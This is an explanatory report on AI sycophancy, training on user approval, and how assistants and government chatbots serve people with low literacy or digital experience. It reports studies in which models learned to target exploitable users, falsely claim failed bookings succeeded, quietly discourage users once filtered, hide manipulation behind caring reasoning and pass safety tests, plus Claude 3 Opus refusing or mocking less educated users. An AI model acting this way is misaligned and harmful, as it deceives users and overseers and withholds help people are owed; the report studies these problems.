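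Other experiments suggest that users may give a thumbs up because they feel understood or more confident, while the developer takes it to mean the answer was correct. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most participants preferred a sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when an AI chose information to fit users' guesses, the users became more confident without getting closer to the truth.

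For someone who can't check an answer against a document, asking the model "Are you sure?" is not much of a substitute. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this question alone made models change their answer 46% of the time. Yang and colleagues put stronger and repeated objections to three small open models, which gave up correct answers 43% to 68% of the time.

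### How much of the blame belongs to ratings?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three collections of human ratings. They considered whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two models, users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset built at Meta.

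The two collections differed most when a user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. Chatbot Arena's gap in favour of the more agreeable answer rose to 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. If so, a developer has some reason to trust paid raters more than users' own ratings, at least on questions where the user may be in the wrong.

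Yang and colleagues go further and argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they begin preference training. After this imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

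This puts more responsibility on the developers who choose the examples. But these models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, not from the ratings of people they were talking to, so the result does not rule out the kind of training that OpenAI blamed as a cause of flattery. Flattery can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models.

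### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' approval. The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and scored the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant towards the first group and away from the second, generated new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising.

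| Setting | The simulated user | What earned approval | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encouragement | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, stall, or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
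| Political questions | Asks about an issue in a way that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained assistant called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Similar training also made larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, behave harmfully.

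These first runs assumed that every user would reward a harmful answer, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people with a gambling problem would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The assistant received background notes describing one group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent. Only the first group rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

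### Why 2% is enough

Suppose exploitable users score a harmful answer +1 and an honest one 0, while everyone else scores a harmful answer −1 and an honest one +1.

| What the assistant does | Score from the 2% | Score from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 0 | +1 | 0.98 |
| Gives everyone the harmful answer | +1 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Gives only the 2% the harmful answer | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

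Being honest with everyone scores well, but targeting scores slightly better. If s is the share of exploitable users, honesty averages 1 − s and targeting averages 1, so the gain from targeting is s. This gain shrinks as s does, but it stays positive as long as any users are exploitable. As in the health card example, the average doesn't reflect how much each person stands to lose.

This calculation assumes that the assistant can distinguish the two groups. If it estimates a probability p that a user is exploitable, the harmful answer scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, and the honest one scores 1 − p. The harmful answer scores higher only when p is above two-thirds.

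How strong a clue must be depends heavily on the size of the minority. If 2% of users are exploitable, a clue must be more than 98 times as common among them as among other users to raise p above two-thirds. If 20% are exploitable, it must be more than eight times as common. An assistant that acts on such clues will also harm some people who are not exploitable. Williams and colleagues found this when they gave both groups the same opening messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

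### Gullible is not the same as illiterate

Williams and colleagues described their exploitable users as gullible or dependent, not as unable to read. The building worker who can't read an accident report may be very hard to fool, and many gullible people read well. So the 2% result is not evidence that training on user approval leads models to target people with low literacy.

The assistant could also learn to identify exploitable users without a description of their character. In another version of the experiment, the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to use this difference faster than it had learned from the descriptions of gullible people. An assistant could presumably learn to use spelling mistakes or a preference for voice messages in the same way, if the people who had them were much more likely to approve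 of bad answers.

Each of the three conditions could lead to undeserved approval for a different reason. The building worker might approve of a false summary of his accident report because only the report itself contradicts it. The engineer seeking asylum might give a thumbs up to an answer she knows is wrong, because she suspects the reception office can see her rating.

The booking experiment, where users could not see that the tool had failed, is the closest to the situation of people with low digital literacy. Suppose an assistant tells the retired professor that it has renewed her library card, when the renewal page returned an error. An experienced user might look for a confirmation email or log in to check. The professor doesn't know to expect a confirmation, so she thanks the assistant and gives it a thumbs up. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experiment hid the failure from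 every user, not only beginners.

### Tests and filters that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests adds a user's wrong guess to a quiz question and measures whether the model's accuracy falls. Even the models trained only on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were exploitable, the difference disappeared. This is expected if a model misbehaves only with a particular kind of user, because a general test may never include that kind of user.

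The researchers then added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

Filtering worked better and often reduced the harm, though not reliably. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before the assistant could learn from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had trouble detecting this, even though the researchers had let it see the failed booking and had warned it about hidden errors. For a benefits office, the equivalent would be an assistant that stops lying about failed applications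 and starts suggesting that applying may not be worth the effort.

The assistant's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning of manipulation. In a therapy run with 10% exploitable users, the model learned to manipulate people by encouraging harmful habits, and it almost always gave a paternalistic justification that appealed to the user's own well-being. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

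The experiments used small models that are now old, and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues do cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which preference training led models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Unlike users of a benefits line, those raters were paid to judge the answers.

### Real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence from ordinary use, based on 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's model Claude in one week of December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly had a language model look for the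 potential for such harm.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with under 1% for software development. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

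The researchers checked whether users liked such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on advice in a way that went against their values, often because they said they regretted it.

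The researchers think approval may reflect a short-term preference that works against people's long-term interests, but they also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. The second explanation is reasonable, since a person who asks for a ready-made letter to a landlord may simply want the letter, and the study does not count deference as disempowering in itself. Asking people again once they know how things turned out would be one way to choose between the explanations. The low ratings from people with regrets favour the first explanation a little, but the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases, so the low ratings partly result from how the cases were selected.

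The study doesn't show how well users could read. Its definition also leaves out low power, because a person with very few options can count as empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her values within it. By this standard, the engineer could be fully empowered despite depending on the reception office.

### Is it capitulation to help after a warning?

Lee (2026) studied how models respond to users in emotional distress in *Adaptive Capitulation*. Lee wrote three short scripts in which a thirty-year-old says the day felt like dying and that people treat them as past their prime. The user then asks what luxury item would make them look impressive, where people meet celebrities to date, or how to lose weight, mentioning diet drugs and surgery. Lee sent each script 100 times to Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1, for a total of 900 sessions.

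The models nearly always said that the purchase, partner or new body would not solve the problem. Claude never went on to help the user get it, while GPT did so in 91% of sessions and Grok in 99%. Lee calls one version of this adaptive capitulation. The model agrees that the world has treated the user unfairly, and on that basis helps with what it has just advised against. Lee distinguishes this from sycophancy because the model openly disagrees with the user before helping.

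The 900 sessions provide much less evidence than 900 different conversations would, because they repeat three scripts at a setting that keeps a model's answers nearly the same. No users took part, so the paper cannot show that the help harmed anyone. Lee's scoring would also penalize an assistant for telling the mother that filing is free and then drafting her message to the agent, though that is usually the right response. Severe distress is a better reason to hold back, but Lee acknowledges that Claude's refusals also have a drawback, since they treat the user's goal as wholly illegitimate.

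The paper does raise a practical concern that people who listen to answers may take in only the part that fits what they already wanted. If a phone assistant gives one sentence of warning and then two minutes of instructions, the caller may remember only the instructions. That is another reason for the assistant to have her repeat the warning before it goes on.

### What would later feedback fix?

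In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Collecting ratings later would help most when users are bound to find out what happened. The professor will learn that her library card has expired when she next tries to borrow a book, so a rating collected a month later would penalize the assistant's false claim that it had renewed the card.

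Asking users later would help less when they never discover the harm. If a share d of the 2% of users who gave the harmful answer +1 have discovered the harm by the time the developer asks, and now score it −1, the group's average score for that answer becomes 1 − 2d. If the honest answer still scores 0, training will favour the harmful one if fewer than half of these users have found out. The high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs suggest that in some areas few would. The widow who doesn't know that the pension is hers could be satisfied for the rest of her life with an assistant that never told her.

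People's approval may even grow over time. Over three weeks, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their interactions with real people. A survey of long-term satisfaction with the AI might not have revealed a problem.

A provider can check outcomes in its own records instead of relying on what users know. A benefits office can see whether a renewal went through, whatever the caller believes. But its success rate has to include everyone who asked for help. Suppose 100 people want to renew. 80 have simple cases that always succeed, and 20 have hard cases that succeed half the time. If the assistant helps them all, 90 renew and the success rate is 90%. If it discourages the 20 hard cases from applying, only 80 people renew, but the success rate among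 applications rises to 100%. Training on that rate would reward the behaviour that Williams and colleagues' filter failed to stop.

Records also can't show whether a correctly processed form was the one the person needed, so somebody still has to ask a sample of users, including those who gave up. For the building worker, that means phoning him and going through the accident report with him before asking whether the assistant's summary was any good. The engineer will still depend on the reception office next month, so a later survey is no better than an immediate one if that office runs it.

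## Do assistants treat people worse when they seem uneducated, and should they adapt at all?

In the simulations with exploitable users, a model learned to treat people differently based on a few lines of notes about them. Ordinary assistants may do something similar when a user mentions leaving school early or writes in a way that suggests it. The evidence that they do is fairly good for some models from 2024 and patchier for their successors.

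### Biographies in front of exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and recorded whether a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or refused to choose. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. One biography described Jimmy, from a small Texas town, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and another described Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and spoke simple English. In the control condition, the model received only the question.

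On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse than in the control condition when the user had little education or was not a native speaker. The SciQ results depended more on the model. In one experiment, the researchers compared users from the same country whose biographies were nearly identical apart from education:

| Correct on SciQ | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
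|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's score fell 26 points with the biography of the less educated Iranian, but only 4 with that of the less educated American and 1 with that of the educated Iranian. GPT-4's score barely changed here, though it fell 2 to 3 points with a different set of less educated biographies. Llama scored lower with the educated American's biography than with the less educated American's, so any biography may have lowered its score.

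Claude's refusals followed a similar pattern. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the control condition. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for educated foreigners, so neither trait alone raised it much. Claude told one user from a Russian village that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and old cars.

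Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that, among the Claude refusals they annotated, 43.74% of those to less educated users were condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. If half of the less educated users were American and half were foreign, Claude refused about 7% of this group's questions, so about 3% of all its responses to the group were condescending refusals. The 3% figure is approximate because some of the mocking examples in the paper answer the question instead of refusing it.

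The biographies were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and all the questions were in English. Few people describe their hobbies before asking a question, although ChatGPT's memory feature can now carry such details from one conversation to the next. The study did not test the conditions that matter most here. Jimmy's biography does not show whether he has trouble reading, is new to phones, or depends on whoever provides the assistant.

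Later results are mixed. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found that on drug-safety questions, GPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated users, and a medical version of Llama was more accurate for users with less education.

### Clues in the writing

Most users never state their education, but their spelling and wording may suggest it. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little technical skill, and uncertain language to imitate anxious patients. MIT News reports in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that all nine kinds of change made four models recommend 7 to 9% more often that patients manage their condition at home. Slang and dramatic expressions had the largest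 effect.

A follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with 36 medical students. The models' advice changed more than the students' when a message sounded uncertain or excitable. But the models hardly ever recommended managing at home, and did so much less often than the students. The danger may therefore be unreliable advice more than a general tendency to deny people care.

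Dialect can also affect an answer. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports an audit of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Rufus correctly answered "is this jacket machine washable?" but responded to "this here jacket machine washable?", a version in African American English, with links to other jackets. Its answers were generally worse for questions in less prestigious dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap.

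In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open-weight models about 2,200 sentences to complete. One never refused. The other, Google's Gemma 3, gave 630 evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, when the user's biography said he was Black. Without a biography, it gave 95 when the instruction was in standard English, 116 when it was in African American Vernacular English, and 16 when it was in Singaporean English. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses safety filters, but for the African American dialect at least, the drop from 630 seems to come from leaving out the biography.

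*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It used a model to translate real requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open-weight models. Improving one aspect of fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because one aspect was how well the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives any assistant less to work with. But correct spelling and punctuation also improved responses, and they usually shouldn't matter.

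These 2026 tests cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. They are good evidence that the problem persists, but they don't show whether today's leading commercial assistants still behave like Claude 3 Opus.

### Three possible causes

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research showing that native English speakers tend to see non-native speakers as less intelligent and trustworthy, and a model can pick up that prejudice from what people write. All 19 models tested in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated writers of African American Vernacular English as less educated, although nothing about the dialect's grammar justifies this. But prejudice may not explain every strange reply. When a less educated user asked about investing, Claude answered, "In my village, we do not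 worry about such complicated money matters." It seems to have continued the user's biography in his voice instead of answering him.

Raters may also be partly responsible. If they reward answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, a model could learn to repeat common errors to people who seem likely to hold them, which would be a form of sycophancy. This fits the finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost more accuracy with less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit misconceptions. It doesn't explain why Claude refused to answer science questions, since refusing to answer doesn't confirm anyone's beliefs.

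Misplaced caution explains the refusals better. Claude told some users that a question seemed outside their experience and it didn't want to mislead them, but it answered the same question correctly for other users. Developers who train a model to avoid misleading people may also teach it to withhold facts from those who seem unlikely to understand them.

The explanations could all be partly true. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same biographies to copies of a model saved after each stage of training, as others have done for sycophancy. The problem doesn't seem to be that models lack knowledge. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found in experiments with Llama 3.3 that a user's stated identity changed which answers the model gave, while its factual knowledge stayed highly stable.

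### Should an assistant guess who needs help?

Suppose a benefits assistant receives the message "how long do i hav to apeal". It could have come from the retired professor, who is still struggling with the keyboard on her first smartphone, or from the engineer, typing in a hurry on a bus. It probably didn't come from the building worker, because his nephew types for him and spells perfectly. An assistant that judged reading ability by spelling would simplify its answer for the professor and the engineer, who both read well, and send the worker a page of text.

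An assistant that simplified its answers whenever a message contained several errors would often guess wrong, even if such errors were a fairly good clue that someone reads poorly. Suppose 10% of users read poorly, and 60% of them make several errors in a message, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 60 poor readers and 180 good readers would get simplified answers, so three-quarters of those answers would go to people who didn't need them. The other 40 poor readers would get the standard text. Guessing from dialect would be worse, since models already associate some dialects with a lack of education.

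Treating everyone alike avoids these mistakes. It is also easy to check, because an auditor can send the same question with different user biographies and compare the answers. But an identical page of text helps the building worker less than it helps the professor, so the worker needs the assistant to adapt to him.

The assistant can respond to what users ask for or do without assuming anything about their schooling. It can answer a voice message by voice, explain a word when someone asks what it means, and repeat a date the user got wrong. But the professor may not know she can ask for one step at a time, and the engineer may not want to tell the reception office anything about herself. The assistant should therefore offer everyone the same choices at the start, such as hearing the answer aloud or going through it slowly.

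The line between responding to behaviour and guessing at traits is blurry, but it helps to ask whether the assistant could comfortably tell the user why it changed its answer. Few users would mind being told "You sent a voice message, so I'm replying by voice." But "Your spelling suggested that you left school early" would insult the professor, and it might hurt the worker more because, in the worker's case, it was true.

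### Changing the form but not the facts

A reasonable rule is that an assistant may adapt its wording, pace and format, but should give every user the same facts, options and warnings. Similarly, the method in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* removes personal details that don't matter to the question, works out the content of the answer, and only then adapts the presentation to the user.

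Assistants should treat form and content differently because a wrong guess about content can do more harm. The professor loses a minute if the assistant speaks too slowly, and she can ask it to speed up. But if it leaves out her right to appeal, she may lose the benefit and never learn that she could have kept it.

An assistant should change the content of its answer when a person's circumstances call for it. Someone without a bank account needs different payment options, and someone in another country needs information about different laws. But people in the same circumstances should get the same options, however educated they seem.

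The other adjustment concerns documents meant for someone else. Zhou and colleagues found that models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but did write with weaker vocabulary and organisation when the request was weak in those respects. The building worker may want short, plain sentences in an explanation, but in a letter to his employer's insurer they could make his claim look weaker. The assistant should write the letter to suit the insurer and then explain it to him in words he can follow.

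### What can a simple answer leave out?

A full explanation of the building worker's rights after his accident might run to 1,200 words and take about eight minutes to play. He would forget most of it. A two-minute version would be more useful, but it would leave out three-quarters of the words and probably some facts, which the rule, taken literally, would forbid.

The assistant can start by asking about his case. If he was hurt in a single fall, it can leave out everything about illnesses that develop over years. The assistant then shortens the answer based on what happened to him, without guessing what he can understand.

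After that, it should keep whatever could change his decision: what he can choose, what he gives up with each choice, when he must decide and what he can't undo. If the fast payment ends his right to claim for later treatment, the short version has to include that. It can leave out the section numbers and the history of the law.

Rare exceptions are harder to judge. If an exception carries a 1% chance of losing two hours to a rejected form, he loses about a minute on average by not hearing about it, which may be less than the explanation would take. But the assistant should mention an exception that carries a 1% chance of losing a year's wages, even if it makes the answer longer, because the average loss is two or three days' pay and losing the full year's wages could ruin him.

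If a summary of the same length for a busy lawyer would mention the lost right to claim, the worker's summary should too. The assistant should also tell the worker there is more to hear. If the essentials are too much for one call, the assistant can spread them over two or arrange for a person to explain them.

### A benchmark for human agency

An assistant can give someone every fact and still take over their decision. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. They had a language model write 500 user messages for each of six behaviours. Another model graded each of the assistants' replies out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

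| Behaviour | The simulated user | A good reply | Average for 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | Asks for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an odd but harmless value, such as buying only hexagonal furniture | Respects it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false claim | Corrects it and explains why | 39.6% |
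| Defer important decisions | Begs the assistant to make a major decision | Leaves it to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Wants guidance but not the answer | Guides with questions | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Treats the assistant as a friend, mentor or the like | Declines the role and encourages human contact | 33.0% |

No model averaged more than 55% in the main test, which covered models released up to August 2025. In a smaller test of nine models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73% and 71%, while the other seven scored between 31% and 44%.

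In the smaller test, Sturgeon and colleagues also varied the hidden instructions that a provider can give a model, telling the models either to support the user's autonomy or to follow requests directly and efficiently. The models' average score for leaving important decisions to the user was 30 points higher with the autonomy instruction. A benefits office that adds a line asking for quick, direct answers could therefore make its assistant more willing to decide for people.

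These scores rest on no agreed standard. When 468 online workers graded a sample of replies, they often disagreed, and the grading model matched their average more closely than individual workers did. Sturgeon and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn developers not to treat its scores as targets.

### When there is nobody else to ask

Some of the tests suit isolated users well. The mother who thinks she must pay an agent to file a free form, for example, needs an assistant that corrects false beliefs without being asked. The learning test is also fair, because its users have said they want to work out the answer themselves. The same standard would be wrong for the mother, who may just want the form finished.

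The test of clarifying questions assumes that the user knows the missing fact but hasn't mentioned it. People with little experience often don't know it. In a study of older adults for *Helping the Helper* (2026), participants with weaker digital skills were slightly less likely to think they could answer an assistant's follow-up questions about a technical problem.

The test on important decisions fits worst. Suppose the mother has until midnight to appeal a benefit decision, appealing is free, and she can withdraw the appeal later. She asks the assistant to decide for her. If the assistant firmly tells her to send the appeal tonight, it could lose eight of its ten points for pushing a specific choice. It could get full marks for listing the considerations, telling her the decision is hers and recommending that she talk to a lawyer, even though she has no lawyer and the office is closed.

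There is good reason for the benchmark's caution, though, because someone with no other adviser has nobody to contradict a bad recommendation. How firmly the assistant recommends an action should depend partly on whether the user can undo it. It can urge the mother to appeal, because appealing keeps her options open, while making clear that she may refuse. If the building worker asks whether to accept a payment that ends his claim for good, it should explain the choice and help him get advice before he signs.

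Sending people to a human doesn't always help either. For the engineer, the nearest human may be an official at the reception office she is afraid to complain about. In some situations, the benchmark deducts points when a reply fails to suggest contacting a person, but it doesn't check whether that person is available or independent. A provider could adapt the benchmark by specifying whom each simulated user can reach and whom they have reason to fear, then deducting points for referrals that would leave them without help or put them at risk.

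## How have government chatbots served people with little digital experience?

Governments in Britain, India and the United States now run chatbots that answer questions about taxes, pensions and farm payments. Studies of these services could show whether real people got the money or permits they needed, which benchmarks with simulated users cannot. But most participants so far were already comfortable with smartphones or computers, and researchers usually recorded their opinions of the answers rather than what happened to them afterwards.

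### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the British government's website, GOV.UK, which has about 80,000 pages of guidance. It searches for the pages most relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer based on those pages and links to them. It is a restricted chatbot, meaning it answers only on topics its provider has approved. It doesn't give personal advice or look at anyone's records.

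The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a small trial of a GOV.UK chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The team invited 1,000 people to try it. Of the 157 people in the survey analysis, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the chatbot sometimes made things up, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and some users underestimated or dismissed this risk because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The post doesn't give the number of these users or their experience with AI, but beginners may have little besides the name to help them judge the answers.

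Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and 641 people later asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting them as accurate only if they met all the standards for published government guidance. Inaccurate answers often addressed only part of a question.

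During the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question. The team had the chatbot ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, which helped bring the share of in-scope questions it answers to 88%. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Getting no answer probably hurts people with little digital experience more than others, because rephrasing a question for a machine takes practice.

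The post also reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it doesn't say how many people responded. The only survey it lists for the app pilot had 45 responses, and 33 and 29 out of 45 would round to those percentages. If this is the survey, only 7% of pilot users answered it, and sampling error alone means the true share who found the chatbot useful could be from about 59% to 84%. Satisfaction was about the same in 2024, when the chatbot used a much weaker model, so it may not be a good guide to accuracy.

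Few beginners probably took part in the app pilot, because participants had to install an unfinished app through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing software before release. The web pilot was easier to join, but the post gives no results by reading ability or digital skill for either pilot.

The service opened quietly to app users on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. In between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). To ask a question, a person needs a smartphone, the app and a One Login account, which requires an email address and a password. For the retired professor with her first smartphone, setting up the account could easily be harder than asking the question.

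A reader commenting on the launch announcement asked what the government had designed for people without a smartphone. The team replied that the ordinary website works in any browser and that it planned to explore adding the chatbot to it. The reader had also asked for figures on people excluded by digital services, but the team gave none. Other readers asked about their own citizenship form or visa, apparently thinking the blog was a help desk.

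In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026), the Government Digital Service lists the next improvement as helping people ask their first question, especially people with little or no experience of AI.

### The tax group's tests

In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

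| Question | GOV.UK Chat's answer | LITRG's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does £5,000 of bank interest mean I have to file a tax return? | That is below the £10,000 limit for savings income, but other factors may matter | Correct and useful |
| Is capital gains tax due if someone gives a house to their sister? | No | Wrong: tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due |
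| My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give back my heating payment? | No, followed by advice to check the income limit | Potentially misleading: the £35,000 limit applies to all taxable income |

A pensioner with £33,000 from a pension and £3,000 in wages would be over the limit. The answer mentioned the limit and linked to the right page, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line. LITRG advises users to read the whole answer, follow the links and take screenshots. The building worker could take a screenshot, but he couldn't read the whole answer or follow the links.

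LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90%, though it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only one subject. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot uses general guidance and not the tax authority's manuals, and this may partly explain the lower accuracy. Tax specialists chose the test questions, so the tests can't show how people on low incomes would phrase their questions or interpret the replies.

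### What 90% accuracy means to someone who cannot check

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people one answer each, and ten of the answers are wrong. If everyone reads the linked guidance and this exposes eight of the errors, two people are left with a wrong answer. If nobody can read the guidance, ten people are. The chatbot's accuracy score is the same in both cases, but the second group is left with five times as many mistakes.

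Most claims involve more than one question. Someone who asks five questions, each with an independent 90% chance of being answered accurately, has a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If checking catches four errors in five, the chance of being left with at least one wrong answer falls to about 10%.

Beginners may also get less accurate answers than the average user. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of clear questions correctly and 70% of vague ones. If a fifth of all questions are vague, its overall accuracy is 90%, but for someone who asks vague questions half the time, it is 82.5%. These figures are hypothetical, but in the 2024 experiment, made-up answers mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

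If a chatbot wrongly tells a mother that she qualifies for a benefit, she will find out when the office rejects her claim. If it wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she probably won't apply, and nothing will correct the mistake. She may already have suspected that she didn't qualify. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier American research in which about half of the people eligible for food benefits believed they were not. A provider should therefore count the times its chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify separately from other errors.

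A warning to double-check an answer helps only some people. The building worker can't read the source, and the professor may not realise that the link leads to the official rule. The engineer might find the mistake, but she would still have to persuade the reception office. LITRG reminds taxpayers that they remain responsible for following the rules, so even a user who relied on the government's own chatbot may have to bear the cost of a wrong answer.

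A more useful score for these users would count an answer as a success only if someone who can't read can listen to it and then correctly say what to do.

### Speech in India

GOV.UK Chat relies on written text, while several Indian services accept speech. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (Chaitra C R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools for finding welfare programmes. People fill out a form in myScheme, a government app, to get a list of programmes, while Prabodhini, a prototype from the researchers' own laboratory, lets them ask aloud. Both tools used the same programme information.

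The 15 participants worked on a university campus, mostly as housekeepers and security guards, and earned 13,000 to 15,000 rupees a month (about $157 to $181). The form asked whether they were officially below the poverty line and whether they worked in the "organised" or "unorganised" sector, terms many of them couldn't relate to their own lives. Only two completed it without help. Nobody used the app's search box, because they would have needed to know the name of a programme. With Prabodhini, one man named his village, said he wanted to open a stationery shop and asked which programmes he could use.

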